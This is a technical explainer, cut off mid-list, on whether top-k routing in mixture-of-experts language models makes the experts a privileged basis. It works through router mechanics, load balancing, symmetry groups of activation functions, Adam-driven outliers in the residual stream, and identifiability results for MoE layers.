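# Does top-k routing make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model a privileged basis?

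## How a mixture-of-experts layer processes a token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in a language model contains many small neural networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture treats differently from all other axes, so there is reason to expect meaningful quantities to line up with them. Does selecting experts this way make them a privileged basis?

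The usual argument that an ordinary network has a privileged basis is that it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This sets the neurons' axes apart from any rotated set of axes and gives researchers a reason to study neurons one by one. Picking the highest-scoring experts looks like a similar operation on a larger scale. But an architecture can single out a coordinate that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise, so showing that experts are meaningful requires a separate argument from showing that they are privileged.

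*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE layers the dominant choice for scaling large language models. They are attractive because they reduce the computation needed for each token. A dense model, one without experts, uses all its parameters on every token, while *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites earlier work in which MoE models use only 2 to 15 per cent of theirs. Memory must still hold every expert, including those a token doesn't need, so *Tying the Loop* (2026) explores sharing experts between layers.

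### The residual stream, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. In a transformer, the standard design, this vector is the residual stream: every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. One layer's work comes to

r_new = r + Δ_attention + Δ_FFN

where the attention part moves information between positions and the feed-forward network (FFN) works on each position by itself. Since the layers only ever add, the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the earlier components. A last matrix turns it, after a rescaling, into scores for the next token.

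A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is still open". Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden activation vector inside an FFN. It is monosemantic if it represents a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Monosemantic neurons would be easier to interpret, but polysemantic neurons are common in dense models.

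The standard explanation is superposition. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite orthogonal. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, and ignoring negative readings recovers the right answer. When two are active together, both come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together, the condition Lasy and colleagues stress in their summary of the original work by Elhage and colleagues.

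A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to pull superposed features apart. It computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The vector z has more entries than x, and σ sets most of z's entries to zero. The variant that Lasy and colleagues use keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions, the columns of W_dec, which are candidate features. Training doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret these features, and Herbst and colleagues point out the known limitations of SAEs and the compute needed to train one for every layer. Experts are appealing partly because they are already in the model and don't require this extra training.

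### From hidden state to layer output

An MoE layer puts N experts, each itself an FFN, where a dense model has a single one. Write x for the hidden state that enters the layer, a vector of d numbers. In the common design that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out, x is a normalised copy of the residual stream at that position. The layer then does the following:

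1. The router, a matrix R with one row per expert, multiplies the hidden state: s = Rx. This gives the router scores, one coordinate per expert. An expert's place in the vector s is its expert index.
2. The layer finds the k largest scores. The experts at those positions run and the others do no work for this token. This is top-k routing.
3. Each selected expert e gets a positive gate weight g_e, calculated from the scores. For every other expert g_e = 0.
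4. Each selected expert computes its output E_e(x), a vector of d numbers. All of them read the same x.
5. The layer forms the weighted sum y = Σ g_e E_e(x) and adds y to the residual stream.

Models differ mainly in how they compute the gate weights. Many use a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that sum to one. Some apply it to all the experts' scores before selection, and some only to the scores of the selected experts. Other models pass each score through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and divide the selected values by their sum. Because these functions all increase with the score, the choice among them affects how much weight each selected expert gets but not which experts have the highest scores.

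Inside an expert, the usual formula is SwiGLU, a gated nonlinearity:

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x),  E(x) = W_down h,  where Swish(z) = z·σ(z)

The matrices W_gate and W_up each map x to a vector whose length is the expert's width. The expert applies Swish to W_gate x and multiplies the result entry by entry with W_up x, giving h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x. The coordinates h_j are the expert's neurons. For example, if W_up x is 0.5 at some neuron, the neuron's activation is 0.88 when W_gate x is 2 there and −0.07, which is close to off, when W_gate x is −3. W_down then maps the neurons back to d dimensions, with each neuron adding a multiple of its own fixed output vector.

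SwiGLU remains the norm in recent open models such as those in *K2-Horizon* (2026), though the details vary. The experts in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) use a squared ReLU, which zeroes negative inputs and squares positive ones. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, keeps SwiGLU but clamps the values of W_up x to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate values at 10, because outliers in the MoE layers were destabilising training. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot AI, uses a variant that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, write as

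φ(g, u) = [4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] · [25 tanh(u/25)]

with g and u the corresponding entries of W_gate x and W_up x. This bounds the two factors smoothly at 4 and 25. In all these cases the function acts on one neuron at a time, and routing leaves that part of the design as it was in dense models.

### One token, four experts

Take a toy layer with hidden size 3, four experts and k = 2. The hidden state is x = (1, 2, −1) and the router's rows are

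- expert 1: (1, 0.5, 0)
- expert 2: (0.5, 0, 0)
- expert 3: (0, 0, 1)
- expert 4: (0, 1, 1)

Each score is the dot product of x with a row, so s = (2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.0). The two largest belong to experts 1 and 4. Their gate weights depend on the convention:

| Rule for the gate weights | Expert 1 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all four scores | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Softmax over the two selected scores | 0.73 | 0.27 |
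| Sigmoid, then division by the selected total | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With a softmax over all four scores, the scores of the unselected experts still have a small effect on the output, because their exponentials enter the denominator. Under the other two rules, the scores of experts 2 and 3 don't affect the output as long as they stay below 1.0.

Suppose the layer uses the softmax over the selected pair, and that the two experts return E_1(x) = (1, 0, −2) and E_4(x) = (0, 3, 1). The layer's output is then

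y = 0.73 · (1, 0, −2) + 0.27 · (0, 3, 1) ≈ (0.73, 0.81, −1.19)

If we ignore normalisation, the residual stream at this position changes from (1, 2, −1) to about (1.73, 2.81, −2.19). Later layers receive only this total, without a label recording which experts ran.

### Load balancing

The five steps allow the router to send every token to the same two experts. Lasy and colleagues note that, without intervention, training tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. An expert that receives no tokens gets no training signal, so it doesn't improve and its score is unlikely to rise later. Developers therefore add load balancing during training, which pushes the router to spread tokens across the experts.

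One method is an extra term in the training loss. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version:

L_bal = ‖ average over tokens of softmax(Rx) − (1/N, …, 1/N) ‖²

The term is zero when the experts receive equal shares of softmax probability on average. Another method leaves the loss unchanged and adds a bias to each expert's score only for selection. During training, the bias goes up for experts that get too few tokens and down for those that get too many. Kimi K3 selects experts on the sum of a sigmoid score and such a bias, then calculates the gate weights from the sigmoid scores alone. In the toy layer, the four sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.73. A bias of 0.15 on expert 2 raises its selection score to 0.77, above expert 4's, so for the same token the layer now runs experts 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 4, with gate weights 0.59 and 0.41. Which experts run therefore depends partly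 on how many tokens each expert received during training, which makes it harder to interpret the expert index as information about the token.

Developers can combine the two methods. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a bias update speed of 0.001 and a balance loss, weighted at 0.0001, that guards against extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

Balancing also shapes the router's rows. Wang and colleagues consider hidden states that share a component μ, and prove that a router close to the minimum of L_bal must give μ nearly the same score for every expert. Adding one constant to all the scores changes neither a softmax nor the choice of the k largest, so the shared component has almost no effect on routing. The proof assumes small scores, and in practice the balancing term is a minor addition to the main objective, so the effect should be only partial. They found a partial effect on 16 text sequences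 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss. Its hidden states grow more alike with depth, and the router damps the direction they share. They saw no such damping in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without the loss. I would treat this contrast as weak evidence, because the two models were also trained with different optimisers, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states do not grow more alike with depth.

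### Shared experts and the dimensions of current models

Many recent models add one or two shared experts, which bypass the router and run on every token. The layer adds their outputs to those of the routed experts. Shared experts are meant to hold what most tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. A shared expert has no coordinate in s, so routing cannot privilege it.

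DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are two of the largest current open models. The table also includes two smaller models that interpretability researchers can study with less compute. The smaller models' dimensions come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). Width is the number of neurons in one routed expert.

| Model | Hidden size d | Routed experts N | Selected k | Expert width | Shared experts |
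|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 384 | 6 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 896 | 16 | 3,072 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 768 | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | none |

The Kimi K3 figures come from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card, and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), also gives 16 experts out of 896. In one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the routed experts contain about 1.18 million neurons, and each token uses 18,432 of them. Someone who could treat each expert as a unit would have 384 units to explain in that layer, rather than about 1.18 million neurons.

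Both large models differ from the standard layer. In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts, so the choice doesn't depend on a learned score. The model also widens its residual stream to four vectors of 7,168 numbers each, but every layer reads a single weighted combination of the four, so the computation inside the layer is still as described above.

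Kimi K3 changes the sum itself. By the account of Li and colleagues, engineers at Alibaba who wrote a fast implementation of the layer, the router and the shared experts read the full hidden state, while the routed experts read a projection z of it with 3,584 dimensions. The layer adds up the weighted expert outputs in that smaller space, rescales the total to a standard size, and only then maps it back to 7,168 dimensions:

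y = W_out · RMSNorm(Σ g_e E_e(z)) + shared experts' outputs

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Because RMSNorm acts on the whole sum, each routed expert's contribution to the residual stream depends on the other fifteen. In the textbook layer, each expert's term g_e E_e(x) is added to the residual stream unchanged.

The number of experts is largely an engineering decision. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose layers have 256 routed experts and select 8. Its developers started from a parameter budget and chose 256 because it is a power of two and a multiple of 128, which suits the way the hardware divides the work. The model's predecessor had 192. The number of distinct features a layer has to handle was not a factor in choosing the number of coordinates in s.

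## What it means for a basis to be privileged

A basis is a set of axes, and writing an activation vector as a list of numbers requires choosing one. Rotating the axes changes the vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. For example, a 5 km walk north-east is about 3.5 km north plus 3.5 km east, or 5 km along an axis pointing north-east. If nothing in a network depends on the choice of axes, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

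Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". Their example is ReLU, the function max(0, z), applied to each neuron separately. They say that tokens, attention patterns and the hidden activations of the feed-forward network have a privileged basis, while the residual stream and the vectors inside an attention head (its queries, keys and values) don't. They argue that it makes no sense to examine the coordinates of a vector without a privileged basis one at a time, as if they were neurons.

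*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the same idea through a change of coordinates. If we multiply all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before. Its coordinates are now completely different, so the original ones can't have been special. An activation function between M and M⁻¹ "breaks the symmetry" because it stops them from cancelling.

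The two accounts differ slightly. The 2021 wording makes encouraging features to align with the axes part of the definition of privilege, while the 2022 wording requires only that the axes be special, whether or not features align with them. The later version is easier to work with because anyone can check whether a basis is privileged from the architecture, without training a model.

### A rotation that ReLU blocks

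In a layer with two hidden values and no activation function, a matrix W produces the hidden pair z = Wx, and a matrix V maps it to the output VWx. Suppose R is a rotation by 45 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Replacing W by RW and V by VR⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because VR⁻¹RWx = VWx. If z was (−1, 1), the hidden values are now (−1.41, 0), and R⁻¹ turns them back into (−1, 1) before V acts.

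With a ReLU between the two matrices, (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1) in the original network, so the second neuron is active. In the rotated network, (−1.41, 0) becomes (0, 0). No matrix in the following layer can turn these zeros back into (0, 1), so the rotated network loses information that the original network keeps.

The next layer can compensate for some changes. If the two neurons are swapped, it can swap its columns too. If the first neuron's input is doubled, it can halve the corresponding weights, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). It can't compensate for a flipped sign, because ReLU then keeps the values it used to discard.

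The obstacle exists only for inputs that reach the bend in ReLU at zero. If large positive biases keep every neuron's input above zero, ReLU acts as the identity, and the network can again absorb a rotation together with a shift of the biases. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy model that did not need its hidden ReLU. Training made the biases positive, so the ReLU had no effect. An architecture can therefore formally have a privileged basis that makes little difference on the data the network processes.

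### Symmetry groups

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, make the argument exact. Let σ act on each of n coordinates separately. Their definition collects every invertible matrix A that has a partner B on the other side of σ:

G_σ = { A invertible : there is an invertible B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z }

This group, called the intertwiner group of σ, contains the changes of coordinates that the rest of the network can absorb. The layer before σ absorbs A, the layer after it absorbs B⁻¹, and the network computes the same function. If the group is large, the coordinates are mostly a matter of convention.

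| Function σ | Matrices A in the group | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | all invertible matrices | A |
| ReLU | permutations times positive scalings | A |
| GELU | permutations | A |
| Sigmoid | permutations | A |
| Power x^m, with m at least 2 | permutations times non-zero scalings | each entry of A raised to the power m |

A permutation here reorders the coordinates, and a scaling multiplies each by its own constant. None of the nonlinear functions allows a matrix that mixes coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every function that isn't constant or linear and has a derivative at all but finitely many points. Differentiating σ(Az) = Bσ(z) gives, for each pair i and j,

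σ′((Az)_i) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j)

Suppose that row i of A had two non-zero entries, in columns j and k. Hold z_j fixed at a point where σ′ isn't zero, and vary z_k. The left-hand side changes, because (Az)_i changes and σ′ isn't constant, but the right-hand side stays the same, which is a contradiction. So each row has exactly one non-zero entry, which makes A a permutation times a scaling. The shape of σ then determines only which scalings are allowed.

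ReLU allows any positive scale factor. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows only a factor of 1. It is defined as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU(2) is 1.95 while 2·GELU(1) is 1.68, so doubling the input doesn't double the output. GELU approaches ReLU for inputs far from zero, so a GELU network can still rescale its neurons approximately. The gated neurons inside an expert multiply two quantities together and need a separate calculation.

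The ReLU group also has a geometric description. A ray is a half-line from the origin, and each ray along a positive axis points in the direction of a single neuron. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group is the stabiliser of this set of rays, meaning that it consists of exactly those invertible matrices that send the set to itself. They also prove a converse, that any finite set of rays preserved by the whole group lies along the axes, in the positive or negative direction. The diagonal ray through (1, 1), for example, can't belong to such a set, because scaling the first coordinate by 2 moves it to the ray through (2, 1), scaling by 3 moves it to the ray through (3, 1), and so on through infinitely many different rays. The neuron axes can therefore be worked out from the group alone, without knowing which coordinates the programmers used.

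That converse depends on the scalings. Permutations alone leave the diagonal ray in place, so the GELU group doesn't identify the axes by itself, even though it is smaller than the ReLU group. The GELU function rules out other axes because it acts only on these coordinates. This matters for any operation with few scaling symmetries. The table also doesn't give the group for top-k routing, because whether an expert runs depends on the other experts' scores as well as its own.

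Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They applied a random matrix at one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy when the matrix came from the ReLU group than when it was a random rotation.

### Privilege, alignment and interpretability

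Saying that a basis is "special" can mean several things, and arguments about neurons or experts often slide between them.

- *Privilege* is a fact about the architecture: its operations treat these axes differently from others.
- *Alignment* is a fact about a trained model: its features lie along the axes, one to each.
- *Interpretability* is a fact about the model and its human readers: a person can say what each axis represents.

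Polysemantic neurons are the standard example of a basis that is privileged even though its directions don't each represent a single feature. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer to reproduce ten synthetic features through five neurons. They varied how often each feature was zero, and for each setting trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error. Neurons tended to represent one feature each when the features were active often, but began to represent several as the features became rarer. A single network could contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

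The same thing happened when the task required the nonlinearity. These networks had 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which ReLU neurons can do in pairs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Frequent features got their own neurons, while rare features shared neurons. All these networks had the same activation function and therefore the same symmetry group, so changing only the statistics of the data was enough to determine whether features aligned with neurons.

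Even when features in the small networks did not align with single neurons, however, they typically corresponded to particular sets of neurons. A monosemantic neuron is the case where the set has one member. Many neurons in the absolute-value networks also had one main feature with a large weight and one or two others with smaller weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to anyone who inspects only its strongest activations, but its weaker activations reflect a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that people had already found neurons like this in real language models.

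Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that the feed-forward neurons in real transformers would be readable, because they have an activation function and outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by four to one. But the researchers found it hard to form hypotheses about these neurons, except for those about 5 per cent of the way through the model. Many of those responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

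Joining two networks gives another kind of evidence on alignment. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points, each about 91 per cent accurate, and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through an adapter. An adapter that could use any linear map nearly preserved the accuracy. One restricted to permutations and positive scalings lowered accuracy appreciably more, though by less than 10 per cent at all but one layer. If both networks had stored the same features one to a neuron, reordering and rescaling the neurons would have been enough. The success of the unrestricted adapter suggests that both networks hold most of the same information but spread part of it across their neurons in different ways.

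Godfrey and colleagues tested whether privilege makes the axes easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which counts how many units in an image model match a concept from a fixed list. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the axes away from the neurons. The count didn't fall in a version they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point, the count rose with rotation. These results are what one would expect if the activation function makes neurons easier to interpret than random directions. The comparison is imperfect, because the models without the ReLU had far fewer matching units to begin with, and the method can't detect visual concepts that aren't on its list.

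A direction also doesn't need a privileged basis to be interpretable. For example, researchers have found a direction for gender in word embeddings, where no axis is special, by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

Axes can become special even when the architecture doesn't single them out, as happens in the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so applying the same rotation to all these matrices leaves the model's function unchanged. The rotation must be the same because the layers all add to one running total. Theory therefore predicts no special coordinates, but Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

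Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, and counted values above 6 or below −6 as outliers. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with outliers. A feature pointing in a random direction contributes only about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of its length to each coordinate, so large features should be spread thinly over all of them.

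Because a threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = average of (x_i − mean)⁴ / (average of (x_i − mean)²)²

The kurtosis is calculated over the coordinates of each activation vector, then averaged over many tokens. If no basis is privileged, an activation vector should be a sum of random directions. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to rescaling, and a sum of normal variables is again normal. The kurtosis should therefore be close to 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. In a vector of 1,280 normally distributed coordinates, making one coordinate 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

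A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they aren't, because it could also arise if the features' own strengths were normally distributed. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues then examined the parts of the system that depend on the choice of axes. One was layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that subtracts no mean and has one scale for all coordinates. The new model performed just as well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

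Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, and adding a large number to a small one loses digits, so it might help to keep features of different sizes in different coordinates. To test this, they randomly rotated all the weights of the finished model. The loss had been 3.02, and the rotation changed it by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Precision in the forward pass was evidently not a problem, but it might still have mattered for the gradients during training. So they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one at each point.

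Both models learned as well as the original, and in both the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, rotating the activations back into the axes that the layers compute in brought back the heavy tails. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained, mostly in the early layers. The outliers therefore depend on all the layers working in the same axes, and the model learns equally well without them in its residual stream.

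The remaining candidate was the optimiser. Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves mostly in the first coordinate, while Adam's first step is about equally large in both. If the axes were rotated so that the same gradient became about (3, 0), Adam would move straight along it. Its path therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the effect to Adam because it was the strongest source of basis dependence they had not ruled out, but they said that some unidentified mechanism could still be responsible.

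Researchers later made the direct comparison on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They trained it once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose training path doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so a shorter training run can't explain its low kurtosis. For a model of this size, the result settles the question in favour of the 2023 hypothesis. The comparison doesn't show exactly how Adam produces the outliers, or whether anything else contributes to them in models thousands of times larger.

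Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is a similar case. Godfrey and colleagues note that it weakens the scaling symmetry of ReLU. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different penalties, and training then pushes toward the set with the smaller one. In general, a symmetry of the function need not be a symmetry of training, so a complete argument that a coordinate is not privileged has to cover both.

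Adam's effect on the residual stream falls far short of giving its coordinates meanings. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Sparse autoencoders trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single fitted rotation of the activations they worked almost as well as on their own copy. McCann concludes that the copies represent the same things in axes that differ by an essentially random rotation. The fitted rotation is as far from "no rotation" as a random one would be, but a random reordering of the coordinates would give nearly the same distance, so the match between the rotation's eigenvalues and those of random rotations is better evidence. If the conclusion is right, Adam can give certain coordinates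 unusual values in every model even though a given coordinate in one copy has no counterpart in another.

### Blocks instead of axes

In a block decomposition, the architecture fixes how a space is divided into subspaces but fixes no axes within them. This is an intermediate case between a space with privileged axes and one with none. The attention heads of a transformer are the clearest example.

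A head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j at each position j. It averages these with the weights A_ij of its attention pattern, which gives r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j at position i, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹ without changing what the head adds. The averaging is linear, so r_i becomes M r_i, and M⁻¹ then cancels M. This is why Elhage and colleagues list the value vectors among those without a privileged basis.

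However, a matrix that mixes different heads in the concatenated value vectors doesn't cancel, because each head averages over positions with its own weights. For example, a layer could have two heads with one dimension each, where the first attends only to position 1 and the second only to position 2. If position 1 holds the values (1, 0) and position 2 holds (0, 0), the first head outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, which gives (1, 0). If position 1 held (0, −1) instead, both heads would output 0, which gives (0, 0).

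Applying the 45-degree rotation from before to the values at each position turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and (0, −1) into (0.71, −0.71). In both cases, the first head collects 0.71 from position 1 and the second collects 0 from position 2. The two inputs gave different results with the original heads but now give the same result, so no later matrix can separate them. Mixing would be safe only if the two heads always had the same attention pattern.

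The allowed changes are therefore any invertible matrix within each head, plus any reordering of the heads. McCann lists the same two kinds among a small transformer's symmetries, but with rotations instead of general invertible matrices. A typical model in the 2021 paper has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so its combined value space has 768 dimensions. The table gives the number of adjustable constants in a change of coordinates on such a space, ignoring reorderings.

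| Structure of the space | Allowed changes of coordinates | Adjustable constants |
|---|---|---|
| No privileged basis | any invertible matrix | 589,824 |
| Blocks (12 heads of 64 dimensions) | any invertible matrix within each head | 49,152 |
| Privileged axes (768 ReLU neurons) | a positive scaling of each neuron | 768 |

A privileged basis is thus a block decomposition in which every block is one-dimensional. The power functions in the earlier table fit this exactly, since they allow only reordering the coordinates and scaling each by any non-zero factor. ReLU is slightly stricter because the factors must be positive.

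Fewer questions make sense for a privileged block than for privileged axes. We can ask which positions head 7 attends to and what information it moves. The product W_O W_V, which describes everything the head can copy, doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for the value vector, because a change of basis M turns it into W_O M⁻¹M W_V, and M⁻¹M cancels. But it makes no sense to ask what the third coordinate of head 7's value vector represents, since another set of weights with the same behaviour would have a different third coordinate. Like a neuron, a privileged block can also do several unrelated jobs.

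Blocks in one space also do not carry over to another. The architecture gives each head a separate value space, but each head writes into the residual stream through its own W_O, and the subspaces they write to can overlap. The 12 heads of a single layer could together fill all 768 dimensions, and every other layer adds its output to the same vector.

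## Top-k selection compared with elementwise nonlinearities

Top-k routing privileges the expert index, because the rest of the layer cannot undo a general rotation of the router scores. The calculation by Godfrey and colleagues doesn't cover top-k routing, so it needs a separate derivation. The symmetry group of top-k routing is stricter than the ReLU group in one respect and looser in another.

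### Changes of the scores that the layer can absorb

Multiplying the scores by a matrix A is the same as replacing the router R with AR. We say the layer absorbs A if renumbering the experts, or multiplying their output matrices W_down by constants, restores the layer's original function. We assume for now that the gate weights come from a softmax over the selected scores.

Two kinds of change leave the layer's output the same. We can renumber the experts, moving each router row along with its expert, because the sum Σ g_e E_e(x) doesn't depend on the order of its terms. We can also add the same number to all of a token's scores because, as we saw with load balancing, this affects neither the selection nor the softmax. The number can differ from token to token.

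To see what else might work, start with k = 1. The space of score vectors then divides into N regions, one for each expert, according to which score is largest. An absorbable change must carry each region onto a region. Once we have undone any renumbering, every region stays where it was, and so does the boundary between the regions of experts i and j, which lies where s_i = s_j. The difference (As)_i − (As)_j is linear in the scores and equals zero on this boundary, so it must be a multiple of s_i − s_j:

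(As)_i − (As)_j = c_ij (s_i − s_j), with c_ij > 0

These differences also have to add up. For experts 1, 2 and 3,

c_13 (s_1 − s_3) = c_12 (s_1 − s_2) + c_23 (s_2 − s_3)

If the scores can vary freely, this holds only when the three constants are equal. One constant c therefore applies to every pair of experts, which leaves

(As)_e = c·s_e + m(s)

where m(s) is the same for all experts. The only possibilities, apart from renumbering, are a common positive rescaling and a common shift.

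For larger k, the selection still changes only where two scores are equal, so the same formula holds. But rescaling the scores by c now changes the ratio of two selected experts' gate weights from e^(s_i − s_j) to e^(c(s_i − s_j)). For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. This change varies from token to token, so constant factors in the experts can't correct it, and c must be 1.

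A rotation generally breaks the pattern. Let k = 1, and suppose that experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores by a wide margin. Rotating by 45 degrees anticlockwise in the plane of these two scores has the following effect on two tokens:

| Token | Scores before | Expert before | Scores after | Expert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | (0.71, 2.12) | 2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 | (−0.71, 2.12) | 2 |

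Tokens A and B used to go to different experts, but after the rotation both go to expert 2. The router now picks expert 1 only when the original s_2 is negative, so the boundary has moved from s_1 = s_2 to s_2 = 0. Renumbering the experts can't restore the old assignment, because the new expert 2 would have to compute the old expert 1's output for token A and the old expert 2's output for token B.

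A few rotations succeed because they only renumber the experts. For instance, rotating three scores by 120 degrees about the diagonal (1, 1, 1) moves each score to the next expert. These cases are isolated, and a rotation of 119 degrees about the same diagonal fails.

### When two layers compute the same function

The derivation allows only linear changes of the scores and simple adjustments to the experts, so it doesn't rule out two layers computing the same function in some less obvious way, with quite different experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that this is impossible under certain conditions. Their experts are ReLU networks, and each expert's score is s_e = r_e·x + b_e, where r_e is its router row and b_e is a bias.

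One theorem covers dense gating, where all the experts run and a softmax over all the scores weights them. Suppose that two such layers give the same output for every x, and that within each layer

- no two experts compute the same function, and
- no two pairs of experts have the same difference between their router rows, so that r_1 − r_2, for example, is different from r_2 − r_3.

Then the layers have the same number of experts, and we can turn one into the other by renumbering the experts, adding the same vector to every router row and adding the same constant to every bias. Each expert computes the same function as its counterpart.

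The proof sets the two outputs equal and multiplies out the softmax denominators. With primes marking the second layer, this gives

Σ_i Σ_j e^((r_i + r′_j)·x + b_i + b′_j) · (E_i(x) − E′_j(x)) = 0

Within a small enough region of inputs, each ReLU expert is a linear function plus a constant. Exponentials with different growth rates can't cancel, even with polynomial coefficients, so only terms with the same r_i + r′_j can cancel. If no other term has the same sum, E_i and E′_j must be equal. The condition on the row differences ensures enough such terms to match all the experts.

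Without that condition the conclusion can fail. Take an input x that is a single number, and three experts with router rows −1, 0 and 1, so that the two neighbouring differences are equal. Let each expert return a constant. Tran and colleagues derive a family of such layers that compute the same function with different experts. One choice of the constants gives

y = (−5·e^(−x) + 0·3 + 10·2e^x) / (e^(−x) + 3 + 2e^x)

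y′ = (−5·2e^(−x) + 1·5 + 10·3e^x) / (2e^(−x) + 5 + 3e^x)

Both expressions simplify to 5(2e^x − 1)/(e^x + 1), so both layers return 2.5 at x = 0 and approach 10 for large x. But the middle expert returns 0 in one layer and 1 in the other, and no renumbering or common shift relates the two layers.

The theorem for top-k routing with k above 1 needs stronger conditions:

- no two experts in a layer agree throughout any region of inputs, however small, and
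- the differences between successive router rows, r_1 − r_2, r_2 − r_3 and so on, are linearly independent.

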